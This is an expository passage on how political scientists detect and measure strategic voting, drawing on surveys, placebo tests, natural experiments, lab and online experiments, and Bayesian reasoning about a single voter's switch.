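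A favourite's rank is only a rough guide to whether a compromise pays. Eggers and Vivyan replaced it with a number, τ (the Greek letter tau), which measures each voter's incentive to misreport under plurality. In the notation used earlier, W(v) is the voter's expected utility from casting ballot v. Among all the votes for someone other than the favourite, the "best insincere vote" is the one with the highest W. Then:

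τ = W(best insincere vote) − W(vote for the favourite)

A positive τ means that the voter can expect a better result from deserting. For the voter with utilities of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, a switch to B has

τ = 6·p(BC) − 8·p(AB) − 10·p(AC)

which is the left side of the earlier condition for a compromise minus the right side. With the probabilities used earlier, τ is 0.042 when B and C are the likely leaders and −0.024 when all three pairs are equally likely to tie.

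To calculate τ for real voters, Eggers and Vivyan used respondents' ratings of each party from 0 to 10 as utilities. They estimated pivot probabilities with a model of how each constituency's election might have gone. The model centred on the actual result and allowed for about as much variation as forecasters' errors had shown. A party that averaged 30 percent in the model would typically land within about 5 points of that figure.

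They applied the measure to 24,923 respondents from the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015.

| | τ zero or negative | τ positive |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 16,857 | 8,066 |
| Cast the best insincere vote | 586 | 3,124 |
| Share | 3.5% | 38.7% |

Eggers and Vivyan call the difference between the two shares, about 35 percentage points, "strategic responsiveness". If people deserted their favourites only out of carelessness or protest, with no regard for the race, the shares should be about equal. The share who deserted their favourite also rose steadily with the size of the incentive, reaching about half among the tenth of respondents with the highest τ.

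The difference was 28 points for voters under 30 and 38 points for those over 60. It was 40 points in the top third of incomes and 33 in the bottom third. Differences in knowledge did not explain these gaps, but older voters were more likely to think that a vote for a small party is wasted, which explained part of the age gap.

τ is based on the actual results, so it measures the incentive a voter faced, not the one the voter perceived. Eggers and Vivyan designed it this way because they wanted to know whether people vote in ways that serve their interests, whatever their reasoning. Someone who votes for B on a friend's advice counts as responding strategically if τ is positive, and someone who compromises because of a misleading poll may count as making a mistake. τ therefore doesn't show what a particular voter was thinking. Fewer respondents said their vote was tactical than the ratings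 suggested, but the proportion who said so also rose with τ.

Party ratings can also fail to show which candidate a voter wants to win. Eggers and Vivyan give the example of someone who likes the Greens best but wants a Labour candidate to win the seat, because another Labour MP would do more than a Green one to keep the Conservatives out of government. In the terms used here, this person prefers the Labour candidate, so their vote for Labour is sincere even though the ratings make it look insincere.

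### When the vote changes the rating

Surveys often ask people to rate the parties after they have voted, when the vote may already have influenced the rating. Psychologists call the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes cognitive dissonance, and people may relieve it by changing those attitudes. Someone who prefers A but has just voted for B can feel better about the vote by deciding that B is not so bad.

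In *Tactical voting and party preferences*, Bølstad, Dinas and Riera (2013) found that tactical voters' opinion of the party they voted for improved. The usual account of party loyalty is that repeated voting for a party strengthens an existing liking. Tactical voters are a useful test because they voted for a party they had not liked best, so habit gives no reason to expect the improvement.

Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of voting from the preferences that led to the vote. *Sticking with Your Vote* compares people just old enough to vote with people just too young, who also have opinions about the candidates but have no vote to justify. Such comparisons have given conflicting results. Nevertheless, *Can cognitive dissonance theory explain action induced changes in preferences?* says there is widespread evidence that supporting a candidate can bring a voter's preferences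 into line with that candidate's.

Suppose the ABC voter rates A at 8 and B at 7 before an election, votes for B to keep C out, and a week later rates A at 7 and B at 8. In a survey taken only after the election, the vote for B would look sincere. A panel survey with interviews before and after the vote would show a preference that moved from A to B, matching the vote. An analyst might then mistake the preference change for the cause of the vote, when it was a result. The change could still be real, and if it lasts, this voter will sincerely choose B next time, even in a two-way race against A.

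Ratings from before the election avoid this problem, but voters may change their minds between the interview and the vote. Eggers and Vivyan used ratings of the major parties that respondents mostly gave within three days after the election, and some ratings of smaller parties from about six weeks before it. The differences by age and income stayed similar when they used only post-election ratings. This supports those comparisons, but rationalisation common to all groups could still have hidden some compromise votes.

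### Insincere votes with other causes

Rationalisation makes strategic votes look sincere. The opposite error, treating every insincere vote as strategic, may be more common.

The surveys that Blais and Gschwend used in their 2010 comparison of many countries had no questions about what voters expected to happen. They therefore removed what they considered the most important non-strategic reason for deserting a favourite party, and assumed that most of the remaining desertion was strategic.

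A year later, one of the two authors published an experiment that casts doubt on this kind of assumption. Meffert and Gschwend (2011), in *Polls, coalition signals and strategic voting*, recruited students at the start of two German state election campaigns and analysed the 200 who were eligible to vote in Germany. Participants chose campaign news to read on a computer and then voted as if they were voting in the coming election. The parties and their policies were real, but the researchers varied the polls and the parties' statements about possible coalitions.

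Both states use proportional representation, but a party needs at least 5 percent of the vote to win any seats. A voter may therefore have a strategic reason to abandon a small party that seems likely to miss this threshold. A supporter of a large party may also have a strategic reason to vote for its small coalition partner, to help it win seats. The researchers randomly chose which polls each participant could see, so they could test whether the polls caused these switches.

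The experiment supported the theory of strategic voting, but only for a small number of voters. Other factors explained most of the insincere votes. Meffert and Gschwend conclude that the common practice of counting all insincere voters as strategic is misleading. For example, they would not call a vote for a coalition partner strategic if the voter cast it just because a party asked, without any expectation about the result that would justify it.

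The proportions may not carry over to plurality elections, because the participants were students and proportional representation gives voters different reasons to misreport their preferences than the three rules considered here do. Still, if a voter rated A highest and voted for B, an observer can't attribute the vote to strategy without evidence of what the voter expected.

### Finding strategy where there is none

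Mistakes of this kind might seem to cancel out in a large survey. If supporters of small parties desert their party far more often than supporters of large ones, the difference may seem to come from strategy, since small-party supporters have more reason to desert.

*Comparing Strategic Voting Under FPTP and PR* (Abramson, Aldrich and colleagues, 2010) compares elections under first past the post (FPTP, or plurality) and proportional representation (PR) by checking whether respondents intended to vote for the candidate or party they rated highest. In four US presidential elections, at least 95.8 percent of those who rated a major-party candidate highest intended to vote for that candidate. The figure was 68.1 percent among those who rated Ross Perot highest in 1996 and 26.6 percent among those who rated Ralph Nader highest in 2000.

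They found very similar patterns under proportional representation in Israel and the Netherlands. Small parties lost supporters to large ones there too, and desertion was more common overall because more voters had a small party as their favourite. This was surprising, since Duverger had argued that proportional representation supports more parties partly because voters need not worry about wasting their votes.

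Abramson and colleagues called the behaviour "apparent" strategic voting because they had evidence of preferences but not of expectations. Eggers, Li and Rubenson (2026), in *Strategic voting or confounding?*, argue that the similarity between the systems comes from a flaw in the research design. They first reproduced the earlier pattern in a more comprehensive dataset, then ran a placebo test, which repeats an analysis on an outcome that the supposed cause should not affect. If an effect still appears, something other than that cause must be producing it.

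One placebo outcome was party identification, meaning the party a person feels closest to. A voter may have a strategic reason to vote for a larger party, but feeling close to that party does not help it win. If poor electoral chances led only to strategic voting, supporters of unpopular parties should be no less likely than others to identify with the party they prefer. But the standard design also indicated "strategic" desertion in party identification.

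Errors in the ratings could produce such a pattern. Suppose 900 of 1,000 voters prefer a large party and 100 prefer a small one, and everyone votes sincerely. In the survey, 5 percent of each group mistakenly rate the other party higher.

| Party with the higher rating | Really prefer the large party | Really prefer the small party | Vote for the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
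| Small | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Although nobody votes strategically, almost a third of the small party's apparent supporters seem to desert it, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the large party's. The same 45 people would also say that they felt closer to the large party. Because none of this depends on the voting rule, such errors would produce similar patterns under plurality and proportional representation. They would also produce more apparent desertion wherever more voters favour small parties, and Abramson and colleagues found both.

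The placebo test shows that the earlier similarity is poor evidence about whether strategic voting is rarer under proportional representation, because a shared bias could hide a real difference. Eggers and colleagues also tried a more rigorous design, which reduced the false effect but did not remove it. They conclude that isolating the effect of a party's popularity may be harder than researchers had recognised.

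Party identification may be an imperfect placebo. If voting tactically for a party makes people like it more, as Bølstad and colleagues found, some people may come to identify with the party they had supported for strategic reasons. Part of the false effect would then be a delayed result of real strategic voting, but the standard design still could not separate this process from errors in the ratings.

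The problem probably affects the British figures too. Voters with a positive τ often favour a party that is weak locally, so random errors in their ratings would be more likely to make a sincere vote look like a desertion. The 38.7 percent may include many sincere voters, and the 3.5 percent among other voters would underestimate how many. The comparison of Nader's supporters in safe and competitive states, described earlier, is less vulnerable because they all support the same candidate, so errors in measuring their support should be about as common in both places.

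### Working backwards from vote totals

Researchers who distrust surveys can look for patterns in election results that sincere voting would not produce. The political scientist Gary Cox proposed dividing the third-place candidate's votes by the second-place candidate's. If voters know who is third and abandon that candidate, the ratio should be close to 0. If they can't tell which of the two is stronger, neither loses supporters and the ratio should be close to 1. In Electorate 1, with sincere votes, the ratio is 29/31, or 0.94.

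Cox found the expected clusters of ratios near 0 and 1 in British constituencies between 1983 and 1992, though Stephen Fisher later found that some elections did not show them. Blais and Degan point out that a low ratio can result from strategic behavior by candidates as well as by voters. A candidate with little hope of winning may have stopped campaigning, so fewer voters heard from them and came to like them. The ratio would then be low even though everyone voted sincerely.

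A delayed vote in Germany provided better evidence. German voters cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list. After a candidate died, one district in Saxony voted two weeks later than the rest of the country, when the other results were known. Because of a quirk in how seats were allocated, extra list votes for the Christian Democrats (CDU) could make the party lose a seat, while votes for its local candidate could still help it.

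Jörg Spenkuch compared the district with the rest of Saxony. He estimated that the delay raised the vote for the CDU's candidate by 4.9 percentage points and lowered the vote for its list by 3.6 points. If people had only changed how much they liked the party, both votes should have moved in the same direction. Strategic voting explains why they moved in opposite directions. Spenkuch concluded that at least 8.8 percent of the electorate had voted strategically.

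### Japanese towns in different districts

Such accidents are rare. Kawai and Watanabe looked for a similar contrast in ordinary Japanese general elections, using only vote totals and the characteristics of each municipality and candidate. In their model, strategic voters choose as though their vote will break a tie, and everyone else votes sincerely. A vote for a candidate therefore shows only that the candidate is not the voter's last choice.

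One way to estimate preferences is to compare municipalities within the same district. Voters there choose among the same candidates and are assumed to hold the same beliefs about which of them might tie. If a town with older residents votes differently from a town with younger residents in the same district, researchers can attribute the difference to what the residents want.

To estimate how many voters are strategic, Kawai and Watanabe compare similar municipalities in different districts. In their example, one liberal town is in a liberal district and another is in a conservative district, and each district has a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate. If everyone votes sincerely, the two towns should vote alike. If the liberal candidate has no chance in the conservative district, strategic liberal voters there will vote for the centrist.

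Suppose two towns, one in a liberal district and one in a conservative district, each have 100 voters, 50 of whom like the liberal best and the centrist second. In the liberal district, all 50 vote for the liberal. In the conservative district, only 15 do, and the other 35 switch to the centrist, so 70 percent of the liberals there are strategic. The same share may be strategic in the liberal district, but voting sincerely is also their best strategy there.

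Most voters can be strategic even when very few abandon their favourite. Suppose there are 20 such towns, 70 percent of all their voters are strategic, and only one town is in a district where anyone has a reason to switch. Of the 2,000 voters, 1,400 are strategic, and 35 of those, or 2.5 percent, vote for someone other than their favourite.

Kawai and Watanabe's estimates, given earlier, show the same pattern: 63.4 to 84.9 percent of voters were strategic, but only 1.4 to 4.2 percent of those deserted their favourite. Deserters were therefore at most about 3.6 percent of all voters, similar to many survey estimates. According to Blais and Degan, these few votes greatly affected how many seats each party won, because people desert mainly in close races.

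The estimates are ranges because Kawai and Watanabe make only weak assumptions about what voters believe. They assume that voters in a district share beliefs about possible ties, but not that those beliefs are accurate. Different beliefs would lead to different votes, so the data can't determine a single figure. The ranges have also changed since a 2009 draft, which estimated that 68.2 to 82.7 percent of voters were strategic and that 2.2 to 7.4 percent of those deserted their favourite.

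A more serious risk is that similar towns differ in ways the model leaves out. Liberals in a conservative district might be more moderate than liberals elsewhere, or hear less from the liberal candidate and come to prefer the centrist. The model would then count a difference in preferences as strategy. Since it uses only totals, it also can't identify which of the centrist's voters were liberals. At most, it gives observers a rough idea of how common misreports are before they look at a particular voter.

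### Paying voters to have preferences

As in the runoff experiment described earlier, payments can fix how each participant ranks the candidates while the experimenter changes the polls or the voting rule. Robert Forsythe and his co-authors used this method in 1993 to study plurality elections in which a majority ranked C last but disagreed about A and B. Without a way to coordinate, the majority usually split and C won, but polls helped them unite behind A or B. In 2017, Laurent Bouton and others reported another experiment with a split majority, in which 63 percent of participants voted sincerely when they were unsure how many people supported each candidate, but only 28 percent did when they knew. In both experiments, the participants' information changed their votes while their payments stayed the same.

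Van der Straeten and colleagues compared several voting rules in the French and Canadian experiment described earlier, in which participants earned more when the winner was closer to their own position on a line. Groups of 21 or 63 people chose between five candidates, labelled A to E from left to right, at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19. Each group voted four times under the same rule and with the same positions, seeing the full result after each election.

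The researchers checked how often different models of a voter would have predicted the actual votes. The table gives the results under plurality.

| The voter is supposed to choose | 1st election | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their favourite | 69% | 55% | 49% | 45% |
| The vote with the highest expected utility | – | 64% | 75% | 87% |
| Their favourite among the top two | – | 61% | 75% | 80% |
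| Their favourite among the top three | – | 71% | 69% | 67% |

The percentages in a column add up to more than 100 because the models often predict the same vote. Sincere votes fell from 69 to 45 percent although nobody's payments changed, while the strategic model became more accurate as participants learned which candidates were viable. But the strategic model often made no single prediction, because no vote by the participant could have affected the result. In the fourth elections the researchers could test it on only 263 votes, compared with 662 for the sincere model, so the strategic model's 87 percent and the sincere model's 45 percent cover different groups of voters.

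The strategic model did much worse in the first round of two-round elections. People deserted hopeless candidates, and the share of sincere votes fell from 74 to 55 percent over the four elections. But they mostly chose their favourite among the three strongest candidates without working out what would happen in the second round.

A participant at position 7 earned 19 euros if B won, 17 if C won and 13 if D won. C, in the centre, would beat either of the others in a final, while B and D would have equal chances against each other. The participant could therefore expect 17 euros if C reached the final, but only (19 + 13)/2 = 16 from a final between B and D. The participant should have voted for C rather than B, even though B was a strong candidate. Of the participants in this position or the corresponding one on the right, 80 percent still voted for their favourite.

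Some groups also used approval voting, in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Under the strategic rule, voters approve every candidate they prefer to the likely winner, and approve the likely winner only if they prefer that candidate to the main challenger. This rule predicted about 87 percent of decisions on whether to approve a candidate.

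Under instant runoff, which the researchers called the single transferable vote, participants ranked all five candidates. About nine in ten of the candidate pairs in their rankings were in the sincere order. The researchers did not calculate the best strategic ranking, because that would have required knowing each voter's beliefs about everyone else's full ranking, so they could not tell how many of the insincere pairs were strategic rather than mistakes.

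The pattern across the rules suggests that people misreport when the reasoning is easy, use a rule of thumb when it is harder, and vote sincerely when it is too hard. If voters in real elections do the same, strategy more plausibly explains a vote that abandons a hopeless favourite under plurality than one that makes sense only after several steps of calculation. Eggers and Nowacki expected fewer misreports under instant runoff because voters gain less from them on average, and the difficulty of the reasoning would be a second reason to expect fewer.

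Payments do not determine everything a participant cares about. Some people may want the group as a whole to earn more, or may dislike voting for a candidate at the other end of the line. Because the design holds the ranking constant, it can show how much votes shift when preferences stay the same, but not how often preferences change during a campaign.

Participants also abandoned their favourite candidates far more often than voters in surveys seem to. Sceptics cited by Blais and Degan take this as a sign that the laboratory is artificial. One vote has a real chance of deciding an election among 21 people, and a few euros do not make participants emotionally attached to a candidate. Some real voters will not consider leaving their party even when it cannot win.

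Van der Straeten and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap. Five candidates may leave more people with a hopeless favourite than three would, and participants could learn from four identical elections in a row. Participants also had a clear preference between any two candidates at different distances from them, whereas many real voters may like one candidate and care little which of the others wins. For these voters uB − uC is close to zero, so they have almost nothing to gain by voting for B, even when A is almost certain to lose.

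## Applying the tests to one voter

A town elects its mayor by plurality. Last year only A and B stood, and one voter voted for A. This year C stood too, and the same voter voted for B. To find out why, an analyst can ask four questions, starting with those that need the least evidence.

The election results alone don't show whether anyone switched from A to B. If A beat B last year and B finished ahead of A this year, C may simply have taken votes from A. But this voter told a panel survey about each vote soon after casting it, so unless one of the reports is wrong, there is a switch from A to B to explain.

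Under plurality, switching from A to B can be strategic only if the voter preferred B to C. Someone who sincerely chose A over B must have ranked the candidates ABC, ACB or CAB. In the last two rankings, B is the voter's least preferred candidate, and a plurality vote for that candidate can never bring a better result. The analyst therefore has to ask how the voter ranked C as well.

An ABC voter has a strategic reason to switch to B only if they think B is more likely than A to be in a close contest with C. The analyst needs the voter's own estimate, because supporters often overestimate their favourite's chances. If this voter thought A was C's main rival, they had no strategic reason to abandon A, even if every poll put A third.

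The best evidence of whether the voter still wanted A to win comes from asking the voter to rate each candidate, or to say who should be mayor, both before C entered and just before the vote. If A came first both times, a compromise vote explains everything so far. If B had overtaken A by the second interview, the vote was probably sincere, and the analyst can turn to what changed the voter's mind.

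Analysts often have no record of what the voter believed or wanted, and may hope to learn it from what the voter does next.

### Why a return to A does not settle the matter

If C withdraws and the voter goes back to A, either strategy or a temporary decoy effect could explain the return. A strategic voter no longer has to vote for B to keep C out. With a decoy effect, C may have made B look better by comparison, so that the voter really did want B to win while C was running but preferred A again once C had gone. A bandwagon voter might also return, if C had been taking votes from A and the withdrawal put A back in the lead.

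If the voter stays with B, they probably now prefer B, but why they do may still be unclear. The decoy effects that Hedgcock and colleagues measured continued after the decoy was gone, and a voter who chose B strategically may have grown to like B afterwards.

C's withdrawal changes both the list of candidates and each remaining candidate's chance of winning. An experiment can change them separately.

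### Changing the chances, then the list

In one part of the experiment, A, B and C all stay on the ballot and only their chances of winning change. The voter sees a credible poll with C on 40 percent, B on 38 and A on 22, and says how they would vote. Later they see a poll with C still on 40 percent, but A on 38 and B on 22. Among the explanations considered so far, only strategy predicts a switch from B to A. A decoy effect does not predict it because C is on the ballot both times, and the wish to back a winner does not because C leads both polls.

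A switch shows that the voter responds to the candidates' chances, but it doesn't show which candidate they like best. For example, a voter who had come to rank B first, A second and C third might choose B sincerely after the first poll, then compromise on A after the second.

In the other part of the experiment, the voter's choice alone decides who wins, first from A and B, then from A, B and C. Misreporting cannot help here, so only a decoy effect predicts a switch from A to B when C is added. The experimenter should explain that a coin toss decided whether to include C. Otherwise the voter might treat C's presence as a clue about A, as the restaurant diner learned about the cook from the menu.

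| Vote when the chances change | Choice when the voter alone decides | Likely explanation of the vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from B to A | A from both lists | Strategy |
| Stays with B | A from the pair, B from all three | Decoy effect |
| Moves from B to A | A from the pair, B from all three | Decoy effect, in a voter who also votes strategically |
| Stays with B | B from both lists | Lasting preference change |
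| Moves from B to A | B from both lists | Lasting preference change, in a voter who also votes strategically |

Nobody can let one voter appoint a real mayor, so this part must use a hypothetical question or a less important choice. Paying the voter according to who wins would not help, because the payments would determine the preference that the experiment is meant to observe. A negative result would not rule out that C swayed the voter during the campaign, since the way options are presented can weaken a decoy effect in the experiment.

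### What people do when only the poll changes

Tal, Meir and Gal (2015), in *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, ran the part of this design that varies the candidates' chances. They recruited people online to vote in up to 20 three-candidate plurality elections each. A participant earned 10 cents if their assigned favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice won and nothing otherwise. Participants saw a poll before each vote, and a computer then drew the other votes at random in proportion to the poll results.

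*Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2018) analysed a larger set of these elections, with 595 participants. The percentages below come from its vote counts. A is the participant's favourite, B the second choice and C the least-liked candidate.

| Order in the poll | Voted for A | Voted for B | Voted for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 55% | 44% | 1% |
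| C, A, B | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| B, C, A | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| C, B, A | 36% | 45% | 19% |

When C led and A was second, 9 percent voted for B. When A and B changed places, 45 percent did. The payments and the leader's position were the same, so strategy is the best explanation for the increase.

In the top row, where B led the poll and A was second, participants had no financial reason to leave A, yet 44 percent voted for B. Tal and colleagues found that following the leader here lowered a participant's expected earnings. They suggest that the leader, like the participant's favourite, may be an easy default choice. An analyst who showed the mayoral voter a poll with B ahead could therefore mistake a habit of following the leader for strategy.

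The candidates' order in the poll affected votes much more than the gaps between them, so a poll that only narrows B's lead over A may have no effect even on a strategic voter. The analyst should also repeat the test. Fairstein and colleagues call a vote for a candidate inconsistent if the same person abandoned that candidate in another poll where the candidate did at least as well and no rival did better. Most of the people whose votes were hard to predict had either voted inconsistently or repeatedly chosen a candidate when they liked another more and that other candidate was at least as high in the poll, so one switch by such a person could be an accident.

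### Giving Canadian voters the figures

People who have followed a party for years may respond less readily than people whose favourite is worth 10 cents to them. A chapter by André Blais, Peter Loewen, Daniel Rubenson, Laura Stephenson and Elisabeth Gidengil, in the volume by Stephenson and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment during the 2015 Canadian federal election. The researchers selected 5,090 survey respondents who intended to vote for a party in third place or lower in their constituency and whose second choice was in the top two, which gave them an evident reason to compromise.

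The researchers randomly gave some respondents estimates of each party's vote share in their constituency, others the national estimates, and the rest no figures. Later in the survey, respondents rated their chances of voting for each party. The researchers divided the rating for the second choice by the combined rating for the first and second choices, so a higher number meant the respondent was more likely to desert their first choice. They also interviewed 1,194 of the respondents after the election.

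| | No figures | Constituency figures | National figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of deserting, on average | 32.8% | 33.0% | 32.4% |
| Reported switching to their second choice | 16.2% | 16.1% | 17.7% |

The figures made no significant difference on either measure. The researchers also found no effect that depended on respondents' interest in politics, their optimism about their party or how close election day was.

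The null result on the likelihood measure is fairly precise, since the standard errors imply that the constituency figures are unlikely to have raised that measure by more than about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate for actual votes is much less precise and is compatible with an increase of 5 points. The experiment is good evidence that briefly showing vote shares to supporters of trailing parties does little to make them plan to desert their party.

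The study does not show that these voters ignored their party's chances. About one in six switched to their second choice even without the figures, and some may have done so because of what they already knew about those chances. The study did not report whether the figures changed anyone's expectations. If they did not, even a perfectly strategic voter would have had no new reason to switch.

Blais and his co-authors offer other explanations. One is that they gave respondents percentages without telling them that their preferred party could not win or suggesting what to do about it. Another is that voters may also judge a party's chances from what their friends say. Inattention seems less likely, since the figures had no more effect on people who took longer over the survey. The researchers also suggest that the usual theory of strategic voting may be wrong about how much expectations matter.

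How the experiment selected respondents matters most for the mayoral voter. It tested whether information could persuade people who still planned to vote for a trailing party. Anyone who had already moved to a leading party for strategic reasons would have named that party as their intended vote and been left out. The mayoral voter had already left A, so the null result is weak evidence about why.

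### Voting a day late in Lima

In April 2026, voting materials failed to reach 13 polling places in Lima, Peru, so their 55,261 registered voters had to vote a day late. By then, two polling firms had published exit polls. Both polls put Keiko Fujimori first in the presidential race, but they differed on who was second and would join her in a runoff.

Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra (2026), in *Information and voting*, compared these places with 39 similar ones that had voted on time. They estimate that the delay raised Jorge Nieto's vote by 11.2 percent of registered voters and lowered the combined vote of the minor candidates by 9.9 percent. Fujimori's vote did not clearly change. The list of candidates was the same on both days, so a new candidate acting as a decoy cannot explain the shift.

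News about the candidates' chances could explain Nieto's larger gain, but voters didn't simply move to whoever was second. One firm's exit poll put Rafael López Aliaga second and the other's put Roberto Sánchez second, yet they gained only 3.9 and 1.2 points. Nieto was third in one poll and fifth in the other, though close to second in both. Perhaps more voters found him an acceptable alternative.

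The delay could also have affected the vote in other ways. People had to vote on a working day, and some may have stayed away. They could also have seen other news, such as a report late on the original election day that one candidate, who had recently spoken of health problems, had not turned up to vote. The researchers had only vote totals, so they could not observe what anyone believed. Still, the contrast with Canada suggests that information about viability may matter more when it is new and prominent. Peru had banned the publication of polls in the week before the election, whereas some Canadians may already have known roughly what the figures showed.

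### From findings to odds

No single finding settles the mayoral voter's case, but several together may come close. Bayes' rule can combine them. The analyst starts with the odds of one explanation against another, then multiplies those odds by a ratio for each finding. The ratio is the finding's probability if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Here, "strategy" means that the voter still preferred A but chose B to keep C out, and "preference change" means that the voter had come to prefer B. The analyst starts with even odds between the two and has three findings. The voter's ratings just before the vote still favoured A. The voter thought only B could beat C. When the same three candidates stood again, news that B could not win moved the voter back to A. All the probabilities below are invented.

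| Finding | Probability under strategy | Probability under preference change | Ratio | Odds for strategy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings still favour A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Thought only B could beat C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 9 to 1 |
| Went back to A on the news about B | 0.85 | 0.3 | 2.83 | 25.5 to 1 |

Odds of 25.5 to 1 mean a probability of 25.5/26.5, or 96 percent, for strategy.

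The probabilities under preference change are well above zero for three reasons. Ratings contain errors. Someone who has come to like B may also become too hopeful about B's chances. And a voter who now ranks the candidates BAC may compromise by switching from B to A on hearing that B cannot win.

The ratings are weaker evidence if the analyst collected them only after the vote. By then, a strategic voter might have warmed to B, and a voter who had briefly preferred B might have gone back to preferring A. If this changes the two probabilities from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, their ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.5, the final odds fall to 8.5 to 1, and the probability of strategy falls to 89 percent.

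The starting odds also matter. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (2023), Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe give the example of a coin toss that assigns people to treatments. An uneven result might be more likely with a weighted coin than with a fair one, but since weighting a coin seems impossible, we should still believe the coin was fair. If the mayoral analyst had started at 1 to 4 against strategy, the same findings would give odds of about 6.4 to 1 in favor of it, or a probability of 86 percent.

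Surveys can help set the starting odds. The Canadian chapter cites an estimate by Blais and Richard Nadeau that about 6 percent of all voters in the 1988 federal election voted strategically, but 28 percent of those who faced a strategic dilemma did. Neither figure gives the odds by itself, because the analyst also needs to know how many voters came to prefer another candidate. The 28 percent figure also already accounts for the voter having a reason to desert A, so an analyst who starts from it and then gives full weight to the voter's belief that only B could beat C would count much of the same evidence twice.

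### When findings overlap

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent of each other under each explanation. For example, among voters whose preferences changed, those who thought only B could beat C must be just as likely as the others to go back to A after the news about B. The same must hold among strategic voters, and for the other pairs of findings.

The independence assumption could easily be false. People who follow polls closely may be more likely both to see B as the only rival to C and to react when B's chances collapse. Suppose that, among voters who had come to prefer B, 60 percent of those with that belief would return to A, but only 10 percent of the others would. If 40 percent hold the belief, the overall share returning to A is still 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. But the probability of both the belief and the return is now 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, twice the 0.12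 that independence implies. If the corresponding probability for strategic voters is unchanged, the final odds in favor of strategic voting fall by half, to 12.75 to 1, a probability of 93 percent.

Answers from a single interview are especially likely to overlap. A voter who wants to seem consistent may adjust a rating of A to fit an earlier answer about tactics. Asking twice who could beat C would add very little evidence, but an analyst who treated the answers as independent would double the odds twice. Ratings from before the vote, a belief recorded in another interview and a later vote are safer to treat as independent, though a lasting trait such as interest in politics could still connect them.

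The 96 percent probability of strategy assumes both that the findings are independent and that preference change is the only alternative. Meffert and Gschwend found that other factors explained most insincere votes in their German experiment. Suppose the analyst also considers bandwagon voting, in which the voter still prefers A, and gives the three findings probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 under that explanation. Their product is 0.27, compared with 0.612 for strategy and 0.024 for preference change. If all three explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability of strategy is now 68 percent, that of bandwagon voting 30 percent and that of preference change 3 percent.

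The findings are still strong evidence against a change of preference, but they are much less help in telling strategic voting from bandwagon voting. To distinguish those two, the analyst could use a poll with C in the lead, B second and A last. A strategic voter would choose B, while a voter who follows the leader would choose C.

Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe generally treat such calculations as a guide to reasoning rather than something to compute. For the mayoral voter, the calculation is most useful for identifying the finding whose probabilities, if wrong, would change the answer.
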